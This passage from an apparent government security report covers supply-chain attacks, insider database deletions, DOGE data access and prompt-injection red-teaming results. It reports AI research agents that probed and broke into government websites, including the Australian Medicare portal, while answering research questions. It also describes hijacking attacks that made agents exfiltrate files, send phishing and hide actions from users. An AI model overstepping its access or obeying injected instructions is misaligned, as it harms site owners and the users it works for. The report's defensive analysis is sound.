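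A stronger test is to rebuild the program from the same source code on separate machines and compare the two results. This would probably have exposed SolarWinds' file, provided the source code was clean. After the March attack, LiteLLM made a simpler comparison, checking 20 earlier PyPI releases against the project's code, and all of them matched. Few customers could make such comparisons themselves for commercial software, since they rarely have the source code.

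Many pipelines pin a tool to a version label, but this is weak protection because the project's owner, or a thief with the owner's credentials, can make the label point to a different file. According to BoostSecurity, TeamPCP did this to 75 of the 76 version labels on Trivy's plug-in for GitHub pipelines. CERT-EU therefore advises pinning to a hash, a kind of checksum, because nobody can point it at a different file.

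Waiting before updating would have avoided both LiteLLM attacks, which people noticed within hours, but it would not have helped with Orion, whose tampered updates went undetected for months. Waiting also gives attackers more time to exploit known flaws in old versions. When CISA allowed agencies to resume using Orion, it recommended installing every update within 48 hours. An agency can reasonably install security fixes quickly and delay routine releases, although suppliers often combine the two.

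A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a product's components so that an agency can quickly check whether it runs a vulnerable or compromised one. The May 2021 executive order that pushed agencies towards zero trust also made SBOMs part of federal policy. From 2022, OMB required agencies to collect suppliers' written assurances about secure development. It withdrew that requirement in January 2026 and left agencies to decide what to ask for.

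An inventory could have identified a copy of LiteLLM inside an agent framework, but it would not have kept the package out, and the thief would already have had the credentials by the time anyone checked. A product's inventory may also omit the tools used to build the product, so an inventory of the Commission's websites would not necessarily have listed Trivy. CERT-EU recommends a separate inventory for the pipeline.

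Checks on model files would not have stopped any of the four attacks in the table, since none came through a model. An agency can still use file formats that hold only numbers and cannot run code, scan files in older formats, and compare each download with the hash the developer published. These measures address altered files and hidden code, but not harmful behaviour trained into the weights.

Limiting what a component can reach would have helped in every case. CERT-EU advises giving pipelines only the cloud permissions they need and watching for unexpected connections or unusual use of secrets. CISA's conditions for restarting Orion included blocking its traffic outside the part of the network it managed. A model gateway usually needs to contact only a few outside services, so an agency could block all other connections. That should have stopped the March version of LiteLLM from sending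 out the credentials it stole. Agents that browse the web are much harder to confine this way.

Agencies have been slow to adopt even the older practices. In a 2020 review, GAO found that none of 23 agencies had fully adopted the recommended measures for managing supply chain risk (GAO, *Federal Agencies Need to Implement Recommendations to Manage Supply Chain Risks*, 2021).

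## People with authorised access: the Opexus and DOGE cases

Twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter were engineers at the government contractor Opexus and already had accounts on its systems, unlike the attackers who had to break into SolarWinds and LiteLLM before they could use those suppliers to reach others. When Opexus fired them in February 2025, it left Muneeb's account open, and he used it to delete about 96 government databases.

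In the same weeks, staff of the cost-cutting team DOGE gained access to federal payment systems and Social Security records under an executive order. The brothers plainly had no right to do what they did, and both have been convicted for it. The DOGE dispute is mainly about who may grant such access and what checks must come first.

### One account closed, the other left open

Opexus provided software to more than 45 federal agencies and stored some of their data on its own servers, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*. Agencies use its products to manage audits and investigations and to answer public requests for government records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA).

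The brothers misused their access before they lost it. On 1 February, Muneeb asked Sohaib for the password of someone who had complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which handles job discrimination cases. Sohaib's account could query the EEOC's database, which evidently held the password in readable form, so he got it without breaking in. Someone then used the password to get into the complainant's email.

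Opexus fired both men in an online meeting on 18 February. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) gives a timeline of the evening. Opexus disabled Sohaib's account at about 4:50 p.m., and five minutes later he tried and failed to log in. Muneeb's account still worked, and between 4:56 and 5:52 he deleted about 96 databases, including a live one belonging to the Department of Homeland Security. The brothers asked an AI tool for help when they did not know how to do something, and Muneeb asked it how to erase logs. At 6:22 he began copying about 1,805 EEOC files from his work laptop to a USB drive. Three days later a co-conspirator wiped both brothers' laptops.

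Many of the databases held FOIA records or sensitive investigative files. Claims Journal's *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach*, a reprinted Bloomberg article, reports that agencies told people that requests filed in the four days from 14 February were lost. Those dates would fit a last usable backup on 14 February. Opexus later said it had helped customers restore data, but its own investigation found that some was permanently lost.

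### A seven-year check and an eight-year-old conviction

Both brothers had pleaded guilty to hacking and fraud charges in 2015. Muneeb had stolen credit card numbers from a cosmetics company's website. Sohaib, then a contractor at the State Department, had taken passport and visa information about people he knew and about a federal agent who was investigating him. They had also planned to install a device at the department that would give them remote access. A judge sentenced Muneeb to three years and three months in prison and Sohaib to two years.

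Opexus hired Muneeb in October 2023 and Sohaib in March 2024. According to CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins*, the company said it had run seven-year background checks on both men. Their convictions were more than eight years old by then, so the checks did not reach back far enough to find them. But both sentences, if served in full, ran into the period the checks covered, so questions about gaps in employment might have revealed the convictions. An internet search would have revealed them too, because the press had covered the case widely. Opexus now checks the past ten years, which would have caught the brothers' convictions but would miss older ones.

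Opexus said its checks were consistent with prevailing government and industry standards. It also held a FedRAMP certification, which requires contractors to have personnel screening policies, as the Senate HELP Committee (2026) noted in a letter asking the company for an explanation. An agency that relied on the certification would have known that Opexus screened its staff, but not how well.

The check that worked came from a customer, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. The FDIC required a background check before Sohaib could work with its inspector general's files, and its officials found the brothers' records and warned Opexus. Sohaib told Bloomberg that Opexus had hired him on the understanding that his security clearances would come through, and that it moved him from task to task when they did not. If that is true, he had access to agencies'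 data before anyone had finished vetting him.

### What the two investigations found

Opexus's investigation found that the brothers had kept administrator access while the company was dismissing them. Mandiant, working for a law firm that had advised Opexus's owner, counted more than 30 deleted databases and found that Muneeb's account had copied the 1,805 files. Prosecutors later put the number of deleted databases at about 96.

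Mandiant found no malicious activity by the brothers beyond this incident. The jury later convicted Sohaib over the password he had looked up on 1 February. The indictment also alleges that Muneeb took about 5,400 usernames and passwords from Opexus's network. Investigators can miss such misuse because a query from an employee's own account looks like normal work.

Security experts at one affected agency reviewed Mandiant's findings and criticised Opexus for "significant failures". They objected to Opexus telling customers there was no evidence that the twin brothers had taken sensitive information. They also compared the brothers' tactics to those of state hackers. That comparison seems doubtful, because the brothers used an account that someone had forgotten to close and asked an AI tool questions. Opexus admitted to CyberScoop that it had handled both the hiring and the dismissals badly,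 and said the people who hired the brothers no longer worked there.

After his dismissal, Sohaib emailed dozens of government employees, claiming that everyone at Opexus used the same username and password to reach the databases and that other uncleared people worked there. The accusation is still unproven and he had an obvious grudge, but the FBI widened its inquiry to examine it. A shared password would be a serious weakness because it keeps working after a company closes one person's account.

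Muneeb pleaded guilty on 15 April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. On 7 May a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of firearms, which together carry up to 21 years in prison. Muneeb's plea did not include the charge of stealing at least 450 people's tax information from the IRS, so that remains an allegation. The department's case page lists a sentencing hearing for 16 December 2026 but does not specify which brother it is for.

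### DOGE at the Treasury's payment bureau

On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered agency heads to give DOGE full and prompt access to all unclassified records and systems. GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) examines how the Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service, which processes payments for most federal agencies, handled that access between 20 January and 11 April 2025. GAO is still examining the rest of the Treasury.

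Two DOGE employees, whom GAO calls A and B, had access to payment systems. Employee B could view, copy and print data in three of them, and could read a copy of the source code for three. For one day the bureau mistakenly gave B's account permission to change data in the system that agencies use to submit payments. The request had switched several times between read-only and read/write, and the administrator misread what the bureau had approved. B did not receive working login details until after the error was corrected, and GAO found no sign that B had changed anything.

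Employee A had no account and instead asked bureau staff to open systems and show the data. The bureau could not give GAO a complete list of the systems A had seen, because the logs were not linked to A.

GAO selected 14 security controls from the government's standard catalogue and found that the bureau had fully implemented five. One of the 14 did not apply because DOGE staff had not changed any systems. GAO made six recommendations, and the bureau agreed with three.

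| Weakness GAO found | The bureau's reply |
|---|---|
| No rule on how much of a background check must be complete before someone can see all payment data; B had only an interim clearance | Treasury's security manual already sets minimum screening |
| B used the systems without completing security training | Agreed to require training first |
| B never signed the security rules; staff assumed that anyone with a laptop had signed | B worked for the Treasury, not the bureau, and the Treasury has since added a check; GAO had seen no proof |
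| Nobody compared the access granted with the access approved | Agreed to do so |
| No exit interview or signed exit paperwork when B resigned | Its exit procedures do not cover Treasury employees; GAO read them differently |
| Email monitoring did not catch unencrypted payment data sent to other agencies | Agreed to add controls |

The last weakness led to a disclosure on 30 January, when B emailed a file to two DOGE members at another agency without approval. The file listed names and payment amounts for more than 350 people, including staff of the US foreign aid agency. It had a password, but B put the password in the same email. The bureau found the email only when it examined B's laptop after B resigned on 6 February. It rated the disclosure low risk because the file contained no Social Security numbers or addresses.

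A had requested the file from a bureau employee and passed it on, a day before B's account could see any payment data. The file had therefore not come from B's login, and tighter limits on that account would not have stopped the leak.

The bureau did keep and review logs, block unauthorised software, and close B's access on the day B left. Its laptop also blocked access to a USB device that B plugged in, whereas Muneeb Akhter was able to copy 1,805 files to one. GAO could not establish why B had connected the device, and connecting one did not in itself break the rules. Neither DOGE employee answered GAO's requests to talk.

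On 8 February 2025, a federal court in New York barred DOGE staff from Treasury payment systems. On 11 April, it partly lifted the ban and allowed access under set conditions.

### The fight over Social Security data

The Social Security Administration holds bank details, tax information and medical histories for much of the population. According to the Fourth Circuit's *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (2026), the agency's career officials resisted DOGE's request for records that identified individuals. Some resigned, and a new acting head granted access. Three organisations representing seven million people sued. They argued that handing over the data was itself unlawful, and did not initially accuse DOGE of misusing it.

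In April 2025 Judge Ellen Hollander issued an injunction that limited DOGE staff to anonymised data and required them to be trained and vetted, according to MeriTalk. Two weeks later the appeals court left it in place. Judge Robert King wrote at the time that DOGE's access had exceeded that of all but the most trusted Social Security staff, according to Bloomberg Government's *Split 4th Cir. Upholds DOGE Social Security Access Restrictions* (2025). In June the Supreme Court suspended the injunction.

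On 10 April 2026 the full Fourth Circuit voted 9 to 6 to set it aside. Three judges in the majority reasoned that the plaintiffs could still obtain damages, or an order to destroy the data, if they eventually won. The other six in the majority mainly followed the Supreme Court. The ruling did not decide whether DOGE's access was lawful. The appeals court had earlier thrown out an injunction in a similar suit by unions and veterans, and that decision took effect by May (Mealey's, *Mandate Issued In Unions' DOGE Data Access Case After Rehearing Denied*, 2026).

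A different group of nine judges held that the organisations could sue, because unauthorised access to private records is an injury even if nothing leaks. Judge Toby Heytens compared it to a psychiatrist giving a patient's journal to the office janitor. An agency that connected an AI agent to its files without legal authority might face the same argument.

An order to destroy data works only if the agency knows where the copies are, and the government's later admissions cast doubt on whether it does. On 16 January 2026, four months after the appeal hearing, the government admitted that it had given Judge Hollander inaccurate information and might not have fully obeyed her earlier restraining order. It also admitted that DOGE staff had shared Social Security data through an outside server without authorisation. Members of the team may have agreed to share data with a political group that wanted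 to overturn election results in some states. The Fourth Circuit called these admissions "alarming" but did not weigh them, because Judge Hollander did not have them when she ruled.

The law professor Steve Vladeck counted six misstatements, five of them in declarations by agency staff. Democracy Forward (2026), which represents the plaintiffs, says one was an assurance that the court had a complete list of the record systems DOGE staff could access. If so, the agency did not know, or did not disclose, everything a team of about a dozen people could see.

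The government referred two DOGE employees to a federal watchdog over possible illegal political activity but could not verify the extent of the violations, according to Michigan Public's *The Trump administration admits even more ways DOGE accessed sensitive personal data* (2026). The Social Security Administration told senators in writing that its acting chief information officer, who had signed the agreement with the outside group, left in the agency's June 2025 reorganisation. The agency also created new posts for risk and security.

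Other accusations remain unproven. Frank on Fraud's *Data Officer Quits Social Security Administration After Alleging Security Breach* (2025) reproduces a disclosure in which Charles Borges, the Social Security Administration's former chief data officer, alleged that DOGE officials had put the data of more than 300 million people at risk. He said that a copy of the agency's database lacked security oversight. The agency denied it, according to a news report posted by the Office of Rep. Larson. In March 2026 the plaintiffs submitted a Washington Post article in which a whistleblower claimed that a former DOGE member had taken Social Security data to a new job. Judge Harvie Wilkinson, one of the nine who voted to set the injunction aside, cautioned that a whistleblower report his colleagues discussed had not been substantiated.

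Judge Hollander allowed the plaintiffs to start gathering evidence in April 2026. The government objected in the Social Security Administration's *Motion to Rescind or Stay Court's April 14 Order as Improvidently Granted* (2026), arguing that the agency no longer had a DOGE team and that the lawsuit was about the decision to grant access, not misuse. Hollander rejected the motion on 26 June.

### The same controls on an AI agent

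An employee who works through an AI agent is in much the same position as Employee A at the Treasury, who asked for data that was fetched through someone else's account. Nobody can now list what Employee A saw. To avoid this, the agent should pass the employee's identity to every system it queries, and each log entry should name both the employee and the agent.

Neither the employee nor the agent should be able to change those log entries. Muneeb tried to find out how to erase logs, yet prosecutors could still reconstruct the evening almost minute by minute. An agency can make such a reconstruction more certain by immediately copying entries to a separate system, where the people who run the agent cannot delete them. The log should include what the employee asked the agent to do, since Muneeb's questions to the AI tool became evidence of his intentions.

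Removing a person's access is harder when that person has agents. Opexus had to close two accounts and missed one. A dismissed caseworker may also leave behind scheduled jobs and tokens that an agent continues to use. If the agent's access depends on the employee's account, and every system checks that account at each request, disabling the account stops both the employee and the agent. The employer should disable it before the dismissal meeting starts. It also has to recover equipment and identity cards. According to the indictment, Muneeb drove to Texas with a government-issued card six days after his dismissal.

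Read-only access would have prevented the deletions at Opexus, but not the password lookup, the copied files or the Treasury email. An agent that only summarises files needs no more than that. If the job includes updating records, the agent can prepare the change for the employee to submit. The Treasury's mistake is a reason to check an agent's actual permissions against the approved list, which software can do every day.

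Requiring two people to approve each deletion would have slowed Muneeb down, since nobody could seriously review one every 35 seconds. RAND's SL3 has a similar rule for sensitive code. The second person has to be independent, though. The agency that owned the data would have been a better choice than Sohaib, who had handed over a password when his brother asked.

When an employee tells an agent to delete something and the agent agrees, only one person has made a decision. Adding another agent that runs on the same model gives little extra protection, because the same trick may fool both. A second person should approve actions that are hard to undo. Requiring this for routine actions would probably backfire, because an agent can produce so many requests that people start approving them unread.

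Vetting is the hardest control to transfer from people to agents, because an agent has no past to investigate and testing is an imperfect substitute. The employee's clearance does not cover the agent either, because someone else may steer it through prompt injection. Agencies can still vet the people who can change the agent's instructions, tools or model, including the vendor's engineers. They can also review an agent each time someone wants to connect it to new records, just as the FDIC checked Sohaib because he was about to work with more sensitive files.

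## Intrusions by AI tools: Mexican agencies and US federal websites

The Akhter brothers asked an AI tool when they did not know how to do something on Opexus's systems. The intruders who broke into nine Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and mid-February 2026 relied on AI far more, using a commercial model to run most of their commands. A few months later, agents that OpenAI was training and testing probed government websites on their own, apparently while looking up answers to ordinary research questions.

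### What Gambit reported about Mexico

Nearly everything public about the Mexican breach comes from Gambit Security, a company that sells security services. It published a blog post on 24 February 2026 and a technical report on 10 April. According to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*, Gambit found that the intruders used Anthropic's Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs programs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 against federal and state agencies. It listed the main losses:

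- 195 million identities and tax records
- 15.5 million vehicle registry records, with names, licence plates, taxpayer numbers and addresses
- about 5.9 million property records, 3.6 million of them about owners
- 295 civil records, such as births, deaths and marriages

Mexico has about 130 million people, so the largest figure, 195 million, cannot be a count of living residents. It may include companies, people who have died and duplicate entries, or it may add identities and tax records together.

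The volume of data raises another doubt. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, puts the theft at 150 gigabytes of taxpayer and voter data. Spread over 195 million records, that is less than 800 bytes each, enough for a name, an address and a few figures but not for a detailed tax file. The entry also gives January as the end of the theft, so its figure may be an earlier, smaller count.

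According to Gambit, the intruders sent Claude and ChatGPT more than 1,000 prompts, which led to more than 5,000 commands, and Claude generated and executed about 75% of the remote activity. Over two and a half months, that is roughly 13 prompts and 70 commands a day. One skilled person could type that many commands by hand, so the intruders did not need AI to type faster.

AI probably saved them more time in reading what they had stolen. They used OpenAI's model to turn files from 305 internal servers into 2,597 reports, which they gave to Claude to guide their next steps. Without AI, the same reading would have taken several analysts weeks.

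Claude also refused some requests, but the refusals did not stop the campaign. Gambit found that Claude questioned whether the operation was legitimate, asked for evidence of authorisation and declined to produce certain tools.

### Who did it, and what is disputed

Gambit attributes the breach to a small group. The OECD entry refers to "hackers" in one place and "a hacker" in another. Prompts and commands record requests, but they are poor evidence of how many people made them.

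The entry also mentions a denial from the authorities, but doesn't name an agency or specify which part of Gambit's account they disputed. It still classifies the breach as real, based on Gambit's report and expert analysis. Neither account quotes a Mexican agency, Anthropic or OpenAI, although Live Science notes that the intruders broke both companies' terms of use.

Gambit has a commercial interest in alarming governments, and its chief strategy officer, Curtis Simpson, said that rebuilding trust would probably take years. The company published specific numbers that others can check, but until someone does, the totals are one company's estimate. Anthropic and OpenAI are well placed to check them because the intruders worked through their services.

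The intruders' purpose is also unclear. Simpson suggested they may have wanted government identities and a way to create false ones. He added that intruders with this much access could just as easily have destroyed the data, as Muneeb Akhter did at Opexus.

### OpenAI's agents and US federal websites

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways, according to NPR's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026). The company discovered this while reviewing its agents' internet use during training and evaluation. The agents had taken public information from two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sites and accessed Census Bureau data. OpenAI found no use of SEC credentials, no access to accounts or non-public information, and no changes to SEC systems.

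Accounts of the Census Bureau incident differ. Reuters' *OpenAI's models accessed public US Census, SEC data, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) describes the data as publicly available. Mark (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents reached the Census Bureau, SEC and Education Department*, a blog post that credits The New York Times with breaking the story, wrote that the agents got in with login credentials they had found online. Elliott and Huo (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge*, reported that the agents had reached sites of the SEC and the Commerce Department, the Census Bureau's parent agency, "in unauthorized ways", and that the agencies said no private data was exposed.

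These accounts are compatible if the credential gave access only to public data. The bureau issues free keys to its public data service, and an agent could have used a key that someone else had left online. If so, the agent misused a credential without exposing anyone's records. Mark's post is the weakest of these sources, so this remains uncertain.

OpenAI did not disclose the attempt to break into an Education Department website. Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, reported it the same day and set out the evidence on 30 September in a report that the press covered in October. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* that agents made more than 200,000 requests on 17 June to a site that publishes civil rights data about schools, an average of more than two a second over the day. The requests included a basic, failed attempt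 to get around the site's normal filters.

The agents had probably not been asked to hack anything. The data they requested matched a question in DeepSearchQA, a Google test of how well AI systems find obscure facts online. The question is which of four states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of students reported as victims of racial harassment or bullying. The site the agents tried to break into makes these figures public.

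More than 10,000 of the requests carried a label beginning with "oai", and 99.6% of those fitted the question. This points to OpenAI, although anyone can add such a label to a request.

The Education Department told reporters that its reviews had found "no evidence of any impact to our website or databases". Transluce had informed the department only on 25 September, 100 days after the attempt. In its statement, the department did not say whether its staff had noticed anything in June.

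### The other sites in the Transluce report

Cable and colleagues also found 899 requests to the search service of Library and Archives Canada, on 28 May and 9 June. Agents were looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911, and 13 of the requests were attempts to find or exploit a weakness, all of which apparently failed. Officials in Canada and the United States found no sign of compromise, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026).

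It is less clear whose agents these were. Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute the Canadian attempts to OpenAI, although the tactics resemble earlier activity that they did attribute to it. Bot Mutiny applies this caution to both countries, but the Transluce report applies it only to the Canadian attempts.

Agents also probed sites belonging to the White House, the Departments of War, Justice and Commerce, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and agencies in five states. The agents often used the sites in ways the operators had not intended and sometimes broke explicit usage policies, but did not try to hack them. Cable and colleagues found no case in which agents obtained non-public information. Their evidence comes from two outside web services that recorded some of the traffic, so the researchers could not see requests sent by other routes.

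An OpenAI agent got further in Australia on 18 June, the day after the Education Department attempt. While researching medical spending, it got past the controls on a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It reached "public and non-public files", according to iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent*. Mark said the non-public material was health statistics about groups of people, along with internal files, and that the agent had written files to an internal server. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said officials did not believe at that stage that it had accessed personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

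| Government site | Date in 2026 | What the agents reached | What officials or OpenAI said |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC (two sites) | Disclosed 25 September | Public information | OpenAI found no use of SEC credentials and no changes |
| Census Bureau | Disclosed 25 September | Public data, possibly with someone else's login | Agencies said no private data was exposed |
| Education Department | 17 June | Nothing non-public; the break-in attempt failed | No evidence of impact |
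| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | Nothing non-public; the attempts apparently failed, and OpenAI's role is uncertain | No sign of compromise |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | Public and non-public files | No personal information believed accessed |

OpenAI was slow to warn the Australian government. By Mark's timeline, it discovered the incident on 11 August and notified the government on 10 September, 84 days after the agent got in. BeyondTrust, by comparison, told the US Treasury about its stolen key six days after first noticing unusual behaviour. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the review had "not been as fast as we would have liked" (Ruskin, 2026, *OpenAI Says Its Agents Interacted in 'Unexpected Ways' With Government Sites*).

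OpenAI said that most of the activity it had reviewed was routine research, in which agents used government sites as authoritative sources. It said that notifying an organisation did not mean a security incident had occurred, and that it expected to send more notifications. Altman said the most severe event was still the July break-in at Hugging Face, also by OpenAI's agents.

### Whether fewer people can now do more

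RAND places a lone professional in OC2 and a team of ten in OC3. The Mexican intruders spent two and a half months inside nine agencies and sorted through files from 305 servers. On RAND's scale as written, that looks like OC3 work. If a few people did it with commercial AI tools, they worked for as long as an OC3 team would, but with only a fraction of the staff and probably of the budget.

This is some evidence that AI lets fewer people do more, but it should be treated with caution, mainly because nobody has published how well the agencies were defended. RAND's estimates assume a target with at least basic defences, and small groups have long done well against weaker ones. In 2022, about two months before ChatGPT's release, it emerged that the activist hacking group Guacamaya had taken about six terabytes of data from Mexico's defence ministry, 40 times the 150 gigabytes in the OECD entry.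 The size of a theft often depends more on what the breached system holds than on the thief's skill.

The intruders' own skill is also unknown. AI may have made experts faster, or it may have let beginners do work they couldn't have done without it. Only the second would let many new attackers reach government records. There is also no count of people who tried the same thing with the same tools and failed.

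On the other hand, the models were not especially strong by current standards. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, and both companies have released far more capable models since. The same people could probably do more today, unless the companies have become better at catching them.

The US and Canadian incidents are weak evidence of how many people an attack needs, because no person appears to have planned one. The attempts were rudimentary and failed, which puts them at the level of RAND's amateurs. Simple programs could send 200,000 requests in a day long before AI agents existed, but it is new for agents to turn to hacking during a research task. RAND's scale has no category for this because it grades operations by the resources someone chose to commit to them. The Australian agent did succeed in such an attempt, against one statistics portal.

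RAND's method can account for any increase in attackers' capability from AI, because the level of each defence depends on attackers' chances of success. AI could improve a lone professional's chances in attacks that depend on finding software flaws, which would move some SL3 defences down to SL2. It would help much less with bribery or armed break-ins. Two cases are too few to justify revising the scale, but an agency that chose SL2 because it expected only lone hackers has reason to reconsider.

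### Consequences for agencies

In August 2026, former officials and security experts warned that ageing systems, contractors and agencies' own use of AI could let AI agents into federal networks by accident (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face*). Agents had by then probed the Education Department's site and entered the Australian portal, but neither incident was public.

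The Australian case suggests that keeping internal files off the machines that serve public statistics is a fairly cheap precaution. An agency can also offer its public data as complete downloads, so that an agent or a human researcher has less reason to send thousands of queries. Alarms based on volume should catch traffic like that at the Education Department, but they would probably miss the Canadian attempts, in which 13 hostile requests were mixed in with 886 others over two days.

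Outsiders did much to bring these incidents to light. Transluce alerted the Education Department, OpenAI alerted the Australians, and Gambit publicly reported the Mexican breach. In Mexico, the AI companies could refuse requests and keep logs because the intruders used models on the companies' servers. Intruders who ran a stolen or openly published model on their own machines would face no such supervision. Stolen weights can therefore make it easier to steal government records.

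Agencies should also expect their own agents to behave this way at times. The agents at the Education Department appear to have only been trying to answer a question. A caseworker's agent that cannot find a payment history might also look for another way to get it, and unlike the agents on public websites, it would start inside the network with a valid credential. Instructing the agent not to do so is weak protection, so the database has to refuse the request and an employee has to investigate repeated refusals.

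## Experiments on agents that are given hostile instructions

The agents that probed the Education Department's website apparently did so without anyone telling them to. Prompt injection lets an outsider deliberately steer an agent without stealing a password or key.

A claimant's letter might contain an instruction for the benefits agency's agent to replace the bank account on file. If the model follows it, the database receives a normal request from the agent's trusted account. Checking each request separately would protect other claimants' files, but not the one the agent was working on.

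How often agents follow hostile instructions depends on the model, the attacker's skill and the number of tries. Government institutes, AI companies and academics have measured this rate repeatedly since early 2025.

### The US government's test of January 2025

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes an agent working in a simulated office. CAISI tests AI models for the US government and was called the US AI Safety Institute when it ran this experiment. The office is part of AgentDojo, software from researchers at ETH Zurich that also simulates a travel service, a bank and the messaging service Slack. Each setting gives the agent simulated tools for jobs such as sending email.

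In every trial, the agent received a legitimate task from its user and, while doing it, came across data containing an instruction to do something else. CAISI counted the trial as a hijacking if the agent completed the attacker's task. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then one of the best models at resisting these attacks.

CAISI found AgentDojo's attacker tasks too mild and added three kinds: downloading and running a program from an untrusted address, sending out the user's data in bulk (for instance, every file in the user's cloud storage), and sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. CAISI could frequently get the agent to do all three.

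The best-known result comes from new attacks that CAISI developed for this particular model with the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body. The testers developed the attacks on a random selection of the office tasks and tried them out on office tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest attack already in AgentDojo. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the target system.

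CAISI also repeated its attacks, because a model can respond differently to the same input. It chose five attack tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% with one try at each task to 80% with 25 tries.

Success rates varied widely around the average. The agent often ran a malicious program but seldom stole files. If every attack had been 57% likely to succeed on each try, at least one of 25 tries would almost certainly have succeeded, so the agent must have resisted some attacks nearly every time. Repetition greatly helps an attacker, but only where the agent sometimes gives way.

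These figures are out of date, since they describe a model from 2024 and CAISI did not test any defence. The gap between 11% and 81% is still a good reason to distrust any test that uses only known attacks. The October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had looked much safer than its predecessor when tested with the older attacks.

### A competition against 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. CAISI, the UK institute and several AI companies took part in the research. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking agents in 41 scenarios. Some agents used tools such as email, shopping or health systems, some wrote code, and some operated a computer through its screen. The participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded.

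In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no hint of it. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent email, and a hostile marketing message got the assistant to mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A user who read only the summary would have missed the deadline.

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates were this low partly because an attack succeeded only if the agent also concealed the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those. Agents that used tools, the kind most like a caseworker's assistant, were hijacked more often (4.8% of attempts) than agents that wrote code (2.5%).

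CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stressed that no model resisted every attack. Even Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards its score. Successful attacks kept accumulating at a fairly steady rate, so the participants had not run out of ideas by the end.

More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a Chinese model, both scored around 85% on a difficult science test, but attackers succeeded against Gemini nearly twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues attribute most of the variation to how each company trains its models.

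They also reran successful attacks on the other models. The 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of those that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 worked on Opus 4.5. An agency that picks a weaker model, perhaps because it can run the published weights on its own machines, is therefore exposed to attacks devised against stronger ones.

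### Newer models and newer attacks

Anthropic's models have since become much harder to hijack. In its July 2026 safety report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used a benchmark that Gray Swan built with CAISI, the UK institute and several developers. The benchmark has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which were selected because they worked on several models. The chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It was 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, only slightly lower than the 20.8% for GPT-5.5. Among other companies' models, Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest rate, at 16.5%.

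Anthropic was comparing its own product with its competitors', but its figure for OpenAI looks about right. Anthropic measured a 3.1% attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol on a single attempt. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6, attacks that arrive through tools and outside content succeeded 2.94% to 3.77% of the time. The two companies used different tests, so the match could be partly luck. Attacks typed straight into the chat succeeded against Sol only about 0.05% of the time, but government agents that read other people's letters are also exposed to attacks through outside content.

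Both companies have released newer models since. Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on the same benchmark.

*On Task, Off Track* (October 2026), the closest study to a rerun of CAISI's experiment, tested current models on AgentDojo. In the ordinary version of the test, the attacker's goal is the same whatever the user asks for, while in the new version the attacker aims for an incorrect result close to the one the user wanted. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

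| Model | Fixed goal, one try | Fixed goal, three tries | Near the user's task, one try | Near the user's task, three tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.7% | 1.5% | 3.4% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.0% | 1.5% | 5.4% | 10.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 16.4% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 1.6% | 1.6% | 9.6% | 21.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.7% | 4.4% | 13.1% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 2.3% | 13.7% | 32.4% |
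| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.2% | 5.9% | 16.4% | 32.2% |

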